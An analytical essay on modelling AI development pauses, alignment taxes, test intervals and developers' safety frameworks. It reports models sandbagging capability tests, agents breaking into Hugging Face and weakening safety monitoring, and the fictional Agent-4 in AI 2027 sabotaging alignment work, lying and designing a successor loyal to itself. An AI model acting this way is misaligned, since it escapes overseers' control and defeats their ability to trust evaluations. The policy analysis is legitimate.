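The simulation tracks capability F, compute K and safety knowledge S. Gan measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the risk from a model of any given capability. For each simulated day or week, the program does the following:

1. Increase K by its growth rate, and increase S according to the share of compute that goes to safety research.
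2. If research is running, increase F by the reference equation.
3. If a test is due, calculate a score equal to F plus a measurement error.
4. If the score is above the threshold and S is below the level required at that capability, start a pause. Set the research share to zero and move the freed compute to safety.
5. During a pause, restart research at its full share once S reaches the required level, the time limit expires, or a rival comes too close.

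A developer with adequate safeguards can therefore cross the threshold without stopping. The last two exits in step 5 let research restart with inadequate safeguards. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US developers halted, which suggests a time limit of around 12 months.

The think tank IFP proposed a milder version in August 2026. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, officials would consider moving compute and staff from the riskiest research to safety, society's defences or serving customers. In a simulation, the research share would fall after a delay for the decision, but not to zero.

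*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends a trigger based on compute, because evaluations can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It would use evaluations only to recalibrate the compute threshold. In the reference equation, compute doubles every six months no matter how fast capability rises, so a compute threshold works like a fixed date. Unless the threshold is recalibrated in time, it would fail in an unexpectedly fast takeoff, just as a scheduled pause would.

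Written commitments often lack the numbers a simulation needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the developer Magic for promising to pause "in the worst case" without specifying an explicit threshold or what would count as sufficient mitigation. But Magic also commits to halting development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready, a case the algorithm above leaves out. The halt lasts until the tests are ready. In that case, the program would treat a missing test score as a score above the threshold.

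### Pause length as an output

The length of the pause depends on how far the safeguards fall short and how fast safety research makes up the difference:

pause length = ln(current risk / acceptable risk) / m

Here m is the monthly gain in safety knowledge. In Gan's scenario it is

m = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)]

where s is the safety share of compute. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The rest has diminishing returns:

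| Use of compute during the pause | Safety share | Time to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to customers | 0% | 16.1 months |
| Safety keeps its usual share | 5% | 8.0 months |
| Research compute moves to safety | 55% | 3.7 months |
| Everything goes to safety | 100% | 2.9 months |

Moving the research compute to safety gives safety researchers 11 times as much compute, but they learn only about 2.2 times as fast. Gan chose the 0.086 to match the AI Futures Project's guess about how much a year of careful regulation would reduce the danger, and the true value could be several times higher or lower.

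Suppose a developer reaches a capability of 0.5 at month 15.1 with four times the acceptable risk. It pauses and moves its research compute to safety until it has halved the risk twice. The takeoff then lasts as follows:

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's value | Pause | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 3.7 months | 21.2 months |
| The same | 7.5 months | 24.5 months |
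| Half | 14.9 months | 31.3 months |
| A quarter | 29.8 months | 45.5 months |

If a forecaster's estimate of this productivity could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the same rule could add anywhere from 3 to 13 months. A 12-month time limit would narrow that range, because the takeoff would end at month 28.6 in both of the last two rows, but the safety work would be unfinished.

The pause also has to be longer if the safeguards must be good enough for later models too. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the monthly risk at the end of takeoff is about 24 times his limit, so bringing it down to the limit takes 4.6 halvings. A single pause at AC would have to last 17.2 months to keep the risk below the limit for the rest of takeoff, if safety research then returned to its usual share and development followed its original timetable.

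### Catching up after a pause

A developer whose compute keeps growing makes up part of the time it loses in a pause, and how much depends on when the pause starts. As with a constant tax, reaching TED-AI takes a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity. The capacity accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.

A pause that starts at month z and lasts δ months loses the capacity the developer would have accumulated between z and z + δ. To make up for the loss, it must continue until month T, where:

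2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(δ/12) − 1)

For a 12-month pause at AC, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 1, which gives a T of 23.2 months, as before. The table compares this with other starting dates and other assumptions about compute. Without a pause, takeoff would last 18 months in every case except the last column:

| Start of 12-month pause | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 12 months | No growth during the pause | No growth from the pause onwards |
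|---|---|---|---|---|
| At AC | 23.2 months | 25.6 months | 30.0 months | 43.7 months |
| Month 10 | 26.5 months | 27.8 months | 30.0 months | 32.2 months |
| Month 15 | 28.6 months | 29.1 months | 30.0 months | 30.3 months |

A developer that pauses early benefits from the extra compute for nearly the whole takeoff. After a pause at month 15, only three months of full-speed work remain, which the developer finishes in 1.6 months with compute doubling every 6 months. The later pause therefore adds 10.6 months, about twice the 5.2 months added by the early one.

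If the pause also stops compute growth, takeoff lengthens by the full 12 months no matter when the pause starts. If compute never grows again, takeoff is longest when the pause starts early. Most of the extra time in that case comes from the lost compute growth, because a developer stuck with its AC-level compute would need about 32 months even without a pause.

The real growth rate may well fall. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because developers need new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Investors also want returns before they pay for the next expansion. Slower growth during takeoff would mean less catch-up after a pause.

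The formula assumes that research restarts at its full share. Gan also considers a developer that uses only enough research compute to follow its old timetable, shifted by the length of the pause. After a 12-month pause, this takes 12.5 percent of the developer's total compute instead of 50. Every later capability level arrives exactly a year late, and the rest of the compute is free for safety research or customers. The restart rule can therefore matter as much as the length of the pause.

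Catch-up could also be faster than the formula implies. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate and stockpile training data before a pause. The companies' staff would also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

### A run with several pauses

A risk threshold can trigger more than one pause, because risk rises again as capability does. Gan counts both the danger from operating a model of a given capability, which continues during a pause, and the danger from training a stronger model, which stops.

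Suppose a developer tests its best model once a month. It pauses if the risk from operating that model is above 0.0492 a month, or about 5 percent, and moves its research compute to safety. It restarts when the risk has fallen to half the limit. With Gan's risk functions, the reference takeoff has three pauses:

| Month of the test | Capability | Risk relative to the limit | Length of the pause |
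|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.49 | 1.04 | 4.0 months |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 4.0 months |
| 25 | 0.93 | 2.16 | 7.9 months |

The developer reaches TED-AI at month 33. Its three pauses total 15.9 months and lengthen takeoff by 15 months. It makes up little of the lost time because the pauses all come late.

The third pause is the longest because the developer went far past the limit before the next test. Research restarted at month 24, after two pauses in which compute had kept growing, and capability rose from 0.64 to 0.93 in one month. Monthly tests may therefore be too infrequent after the second pause, even if they are frequent enough before the first.

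A 12-month limit on total pause time would end the third pause after four months. The developer would then reach TED-AI at month 29.1, only a few days after restarting. At the restart, the risk would still be slightly above the level that triggers a pause.

### Late and inaccurate tests

Half of the capability scale passes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, so the interval between tests largely determines what a trigger can prevent. The worst case for a threshold of 0.5 is a test just before the developer crosses it:

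| Time between tests | Capability at the next test, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.52 |
| 2 weeks | 0.55 |
| 1 month | 0.61 |
| 2 months | 0.76 |
| 3 months | TED-AI already reached |

A developer that tests every three months comes close to this worst case. At month 15 its capability is 0.49, which does not trigger the rule, and at month 18 it reaches TED-AI. If it instead tested after every 0.1 gain in capability, the first test would come after six months and the last two would be ten days apart. A month-long test would be too slow for this schedule unless research stopped until the results arrived.

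Measurement errors can be large. METR defines an AI's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. METR (2026) reports that its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, partly because it has only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

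If time horizons double about every seven months, as IFP says, a twofold error in measuring them shifts the apparent date of crossing a threshold by about seven months. Faster progress would shorten that shift, but a model whose time horizon was underestimated by half would still have twice the intended time horizon when the pause began.

A trigger based on the speed of progress might be more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A speed trigger would still miss a model that became dangerous during steady progress, so a developer would need a capability threshold too.

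The error could also grow during takeoff. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. A simulation should therefore let the error increase with F.

Random errors mostly make pauses start early, because each test before the threshold is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each monthly test has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the safeguards are inadequate throughout. There is about a 60 percent chance that a score exceeds 0.5 by month 15, before the model's true capability does. There is about a 6 percent chance that the developer is still running research after the test at month 16. Requiring two high scores in a row would prevent many false alarms, but it would give the developer at least another month of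 research at the most dangerous time.

Repeated testing does not help if every test has the same bias. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might train their models to underperform on tests of AI research ability. If a model shows only 70 percent of its capability, it triggers a threshold of 0.5 when its true capability is 0.71, at month 16.8. If it shows less than half, it reaches TED-AI without triggering the rule. The group thinks auditors could probably detect training to underperform by training the model further on research tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and by using AIs to check the company's research for attempts to lower the scores.

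Errors in estimating risk also affect when a pause ends. If assessors put the risk at half its true level, they let research restart too early by the time it takes the risk to halve. That is 3.7 months if the research compute has moved to safety, and 8 months if safety has only its usual share of compute.

A company or government might also raise the threshold when a pause becomes likely. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors to accept that their models are safe, and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could resist. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would postpone the pause by only about two months. A company could present this as a short extension, although the model would be able to do research almost twice as fast by then. A forecaster can represent this pressure as a probability that officials raise the threshold each time a score exceeds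 it. Even a strict threshold would then add no time to takeoff if it were never enforced.

### Holding risk at a ceiling

A developer could also slow down just enough to keep its risk within a limit, instead of alternating between full speed and a complete stop. Gan writes the monthly risk as

risk = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where h is the risk from operating the current model and k is the risk from each unit of capability gained. Setting the risk equal to a ceiling c and solving for speed gives:

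dF/dt = [c × e^S − h(F)] / k(F)

The developer goes at this speed or at full speed, whichever is slower. Early in takeoff, full speed is slower, so the ceiling has no effect. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and a full-speed developer would exceed it from month 13.1. From about then, the developer moves research compute to safety, which raises S and lets the developer go faster later. Because research compute has diminishing returns, halving research speed frees three quarters of that compute for safety.

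The delay is also an output of this rule. Gan sets the ceiling so that, at the productivity he assumes for safety research, no capability level arrives more than 12 months late. With half that productivity, the largest delay is 25 months, and with a quarter it is 52. These figures assume that a full-speed takeoff is equally dangerous in every case. If less productive safety research also makes a full-speed takeoff more dangerous, the delays are 33 and 76 months. A regulator who fixes the ceiling in advance therefore can't also promise when TED-AI will arrive.

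When the risk from operating the current model reaches the ceiling, the formula gives a speed of zero and the slowdown becomes a pause. If the risk is already above the ceiling, a pause does not lower it immediately, so the developer would have to withdraw the model or restrict its use while safety research continued. A continuous controller with perfect measurements would slow down before reaching the ceiling, but a developer that tests once a month can overshoot it, as in the third pause above.

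Risk has to be estimated because it can't be measured directly. In the AI Futures Project's proposal, outside assessors would have the same access to each company as its employees and would estimate its risk over a coming period. The government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the limit, which it could relax if China sped up. A realistic simulation would therefore give the controller risk estimates that arrive late and contain errors, as it does with capability scores.

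*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also makes a theoretical case for a speed limit that changes with the evidence. It models a regulator who does not know how a company learns about a technology's dangers or how much the company cares about harm to others. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives. The paper proves that this rule gives the best possible worst-case result. If the technology has a finite number of levels, it is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have a good reason to replace partway through. The proof assumes that the regulator sets the cap in society's interest, so it does not cover officials who give in to companies.

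## What developers' frameworks commit to and what has happened

A triggered pause can lengthen takeoff only if someone carries it out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that pairs dangerous capability levels with responses. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their training for safety reasons, so forecasters can compare what they promised with what they did.

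### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, would have been fairly easy to simulate. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a February 2026 rewrite. In the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

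Anthropic now recognises two ways of crossing its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of what those staff cost. The second is that AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. The doubling refers to progress, not to researchers' productivity. If compute and better algorithms normally made training 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective. Anthropic would not count a year in which AI tools only kept progress from slowing.

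METR estimates that Anthropic already progresses at about twice its historical rate, which suggests that a company could cross this threshold before reaching AC. In the reference takeoff, the developer would then start out above the threshold, and the outcome would depend on what it must do next.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether development continues. If they rely heavily on the argument that rival models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

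The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in only two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It then delays until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

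In a simulation, the developer would therefore pause only if it was far ahead or all its rivals were demonstrably safe, and neither is likely in a close race. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and promises to "strongly consider" it, but a modeller has to assign that a probability.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this judgement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed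 little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it, which is longer than the reference developer takes to cover the whole upper half of the capability scale.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The main procedural consequence is that an outside reviewer must examine any risk report on a model above the threshold if the report's public version omits important information.

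### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For AI self-improvement, a model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024.

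The second test for Critical would be met later in takeoff than Anthropic's threshold. If research at AC already runs at twice its 2024 speed, the reference developer reaches five times the 2024 speed at about month 9, with a capability of 0.17. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would declare the threshold crossed at month 12, when capability is 0.29 and TED-AI is six months away.

At that point, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which is the closest thing to a pause rule in any of the three frameworks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines that standard, so a modeller would know when the pause starts but not when it ends. The essay also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for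 self-improvement.

OpenAI runs its tests for new models and deployments rather than on a fixed schedule. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and the company's management decides. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

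The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the lower one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind sets no fixed test interval, but aims to test often enough to get a warning before a model reaches a threshold. It then reviews the case for safety before an external launch and, for models with advanced AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use. Internal governance councils approve the response. The company has warned that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In a simulation, the internal review would be a delay of unspecified length.

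### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained when the governor signed it. None of these duties requires a developer to pause.

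The laws could still give a voluntary promise some legal force, because SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. But developers write those frameworks, can revise them, and can keep their legal obligations separate from their broader promises. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents. A commitment to halt that appears only in a voluntary framework may therefore not be enforceable.

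The US government has intervened more directly, though not to stop training. The CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models.

### What developers have stopped or delayed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this and several other halts. Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November:

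| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Work with its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Began by 7 August; much still paused on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
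| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days per model |

The Astra restrictions are the clearest example of a pause triggered by an evaluation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability after several days of internal tests. The next day, it stopped only the work that lacked the stricter controls. It moved safety research to the new secure environments first. Epoch AI had a benchmark score for GPT-6 Astra by September, so the model was not held back for long.

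Experts dispute whether the Hugging Face break-in itself should have triggered the Critical rules. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if an escape and an attack on another company did not cross it. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of exploit. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model before Astra, only High.

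The public also learns of incidents late. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An outside body that relied on public disclosures to trigger a pause would often have acted months after the event. In two more recent cases, which OpenAI described on 20 October, agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, so a trigger based on internal monitoring could also fail.

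Even if OpenAI's two-week halt had stopped all capability research, it would have delayed TED-AI by only about 5 days at the start of the reference takeoff and 12 days at month 15. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards could cause a similar delay. It adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the inference it covers. If that inference takes a quarter of research compute, research slows by 2.4 percent, which lengthens an 18-month takeoff by about eight days.

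Anthropic's delay to pretraining is longer but partial. Stopping all capability research for six weeks would delay TED-AI by two to five weeks, depending on when it happened. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, and its researchers could keep improving their methods. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it does not count as a triggered pause. Its end is conditional, however, because Anthropic will extend it if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory in January.

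The 14-day wait is an internal-use lag, and is much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. By the delay equation, it would lengthen the reference takeoff by about three weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gets 84 days by assuming six generations of models and no progress during each wait. He considers even that hopelessly inadequate. The 84 days is better read as an upper limit for six generations, since researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

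Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. A wait of that length would add about 2.5 to 3.5 months to the reference takeoff. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, but it has not committed to the period it recommends for everyone.

### Calls for a slowdown

Developers' public statements show what might make them accept longer pauses. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic warned that AI could soon design its own successors. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). But it supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that a company that stopped alone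 would mostly hand the lead to others.

OpenAI also argued, in a report that same week quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

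On 28 July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for a pause to begin. The statement is therefore better evidence that staff would accept a coordinated slowdown than that their employers would start one.

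In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing that companies must slow down now. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents as misaligned as those at Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want to halt training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) in November called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could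 not be built safely.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

### How likely a long voluntary pause is

There is a reasonable case that the frameworks work as brakes. OpenAI halted valuable training within weeks of an incident and reports that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restricted Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, which is what a cautious trigger should require when a test is uncertain. Anthropic delayed a training run although its policy did not require it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six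 weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The same events also support the view that developers loosen their rules under competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, and less than nine months later it declared that the AI research threshold had been met. The old policy would have required it to show that its protections were adequate or pause. All three developers have made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to require.

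Both views are consistent with developers accepting delays that are too short for rivals to overtake them. The halts of known length lasted weeks, while rivals are a few months behind. A modeller could therefore give voluntary pauses a high probability but limit them to a few weeks, and allow a pause of many months only if governments or several companies coordinate. The evidence covers only two companies over about five months, and a much worse incident could change how they behave.

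The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they don't provide probabilities for pauses. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance of one voluntary six-week stop at month 15, a 10 percent chance of a coordinated 12-month stop at the same point, and a 30 percent chance of neither. The six-week stop adds 1.2 months to the reference takeoff and the 12-month stop adds 10.6. The average delay is about 1.8 months, and the 12-month stop accounts for more than half of it. Doubling the chance of the coordinated stop to 20 percent, and reducing the chance of no stop to 20 percent, would raise the average to 2.8 months, while doubling the length of the voluntary stop to 12 weeks would raise it to only about 2.5.

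## Slowdown branches in AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has also explored slowdowns in stories. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, has two endings, and the leading company slows down to make its AI safer in only one of them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, follows a much longer slowdown agreed between governments. Both stories give dates, from which readers can infer delays, alignment taxes and pauses.

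### The vote on Agent-4

The leading company in *AI 2027* is the fictional OpenBrain. It automates coding in March 2027, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

OpenBrain's safety researchers begin to suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. An older model, Agent-3, tests Agent-4 for OpenBrain and finds that adding random noise to copies of it makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 normally used some of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes of the model's internal activity also show copies thinking about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to. But such probes often raise false alarms, so the evidence is only circumstantial.

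A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away the lead over China.

In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

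In the slowdown ending, the vote is instead 6–4 in favor of slowing down. OpenBrain first cuts off Agent-4's shared memory, so its copies have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can monitor. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work internally, because it planned to use them to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models only after the lies are exposed.

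OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, reasons in readable English. It is still misaligned, but researchers can see what it is planning, and they use it to try out many training methods. The result is Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-2 can check the less readable Safer-3, which designs a superintelligence, Safer-4. Meanwhile the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

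### Four months between the endings

The two endings reach similar levels of ability on these dates:

| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as capable as the October version of Agent-4 | October 2027 | January 2028 (Safer-2) | 3 months |
| AI at about top-expert level in most fields | November 2027 (Agent-5) | February 2028 (Safer-3) | 3 months |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (Safer-4) | 4 months |
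| Public release of a superhuman AI | Mid-2028 | May 2028 | About none |

The second row is approximate because in November Agent-5 has had no specific training outside AI research, though it can quickly teach itself to beat experts in other fields.

The takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts 13 months in the slowdown ending and 9 in the race ending. The takeoff to top-expert level lasts about 11 months instead of 8. The slowdown looks much larger proportionally when measured from the October vote, because superintelligence then takes six months instead of two.

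People outside OpenBrain would hardly notice the difference between the two endings from its public releases. In the race ending, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to everyone about half a year after reaching superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, it releases a smaller version of Safer-4 after about a month.

### The slowdown as delays, taxes and pauses

The committee's vote resembles a triggered pause, but it withdraws one model and lets research continue with weaker ones. In the reference equation, research productivity φ falls while the research share x stays above zero. OpenBrain also loses about a month because it spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September.

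In AI 2027's slowdown branch, Safer-1 carries a heavy performance tax. Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress 70-fold and Safer-1 only 20-fold, so switching to Safer-1 slows progress to 29 percent of its earlier rate. The tax doesn't last long, since Safer-2 catches up with the October version of Agent-4 by January.

The alignment tax also includes compute. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that OpenBrain might raise alignment training from 1 to 40 percent of its compute budget. If all other compute went to capability research and the returns exponent were 0.5, this would slow that research by 22 percent. But OpenBrain now has 2.5 times as much total compute as before the vote. Even with the larger share for alignment, it has 1.5 times as much left for capability research, enough to make that research 23 percent faster if the models were equally good.

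The extra compute offsets much of the delay from slowing down. Without it, research would have been slower by a factor of √2.5, or 1.58. If that applied throughout the five months from November to April, the same work would have taken about eight months. Superintelligence would then have arrived around July 2028, seven months later than in the race ending instead of four.

The slowdown ends without a clear test of safety. When Safer-4 arrives, some researchers ask for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. A simulation would represent this as a pause rule that lets research continue when a rival gets too close.

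### The scenario's pace compared with reality

AI 2027 says that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in its scenario. A year of events could therefore take anywhere from ten weeks to five years, a much wider range than the four months between the scenario's endings.

Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in February 2026 that progress in 2025 had run at 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027. That is near the top of their range of combined estimates, 58 to 66 percent. They place less trust in the figures from individual predictions, which have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff to superintelligence would last about 14 months in the race ending and 20 in the slowdown ending. After also allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, they put the whole takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

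That grading may have been too harsh about how much AI was speeding up research. The AI Futures Project explained that *AI 2027* had overestimated this speedup for early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study showing that AI could slow programmers down. Part of the gap between the forecast and reality therefore came from the starting estimate rather than from slow AI progress afterwards.

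By mid-2026, AI 2027 looked more accurate. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander credited it with predicting AI agents' rapid takeover of coding early that year, though he co-wrote the scenario and is not a neutral judge. Estimates of research speed also support it. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026. Algorithms account for about half of all progress, so the overall speed-up is about 1.5. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, although with wide uncertainty. The group's November extrapolations of research taste put the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, close to the scenario's date of August.

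### The agreement in AI 2040

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) recommend a course of action for governments and predict what would follow if governments took it, but they do not predict that governments will. They expect that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030 without government action, so the plan delays it by ten years.

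| Date | Step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree not to race | Each side can check the other's compliance |
| To 2035 | Developers slowly build up to TED-AI | High confidence that each step is safe |
| 2035 | Developers pause | AI has reached TED-AI |
| 2040 | Development resumes and reaches superintelligence | Very high confidence in alignment |

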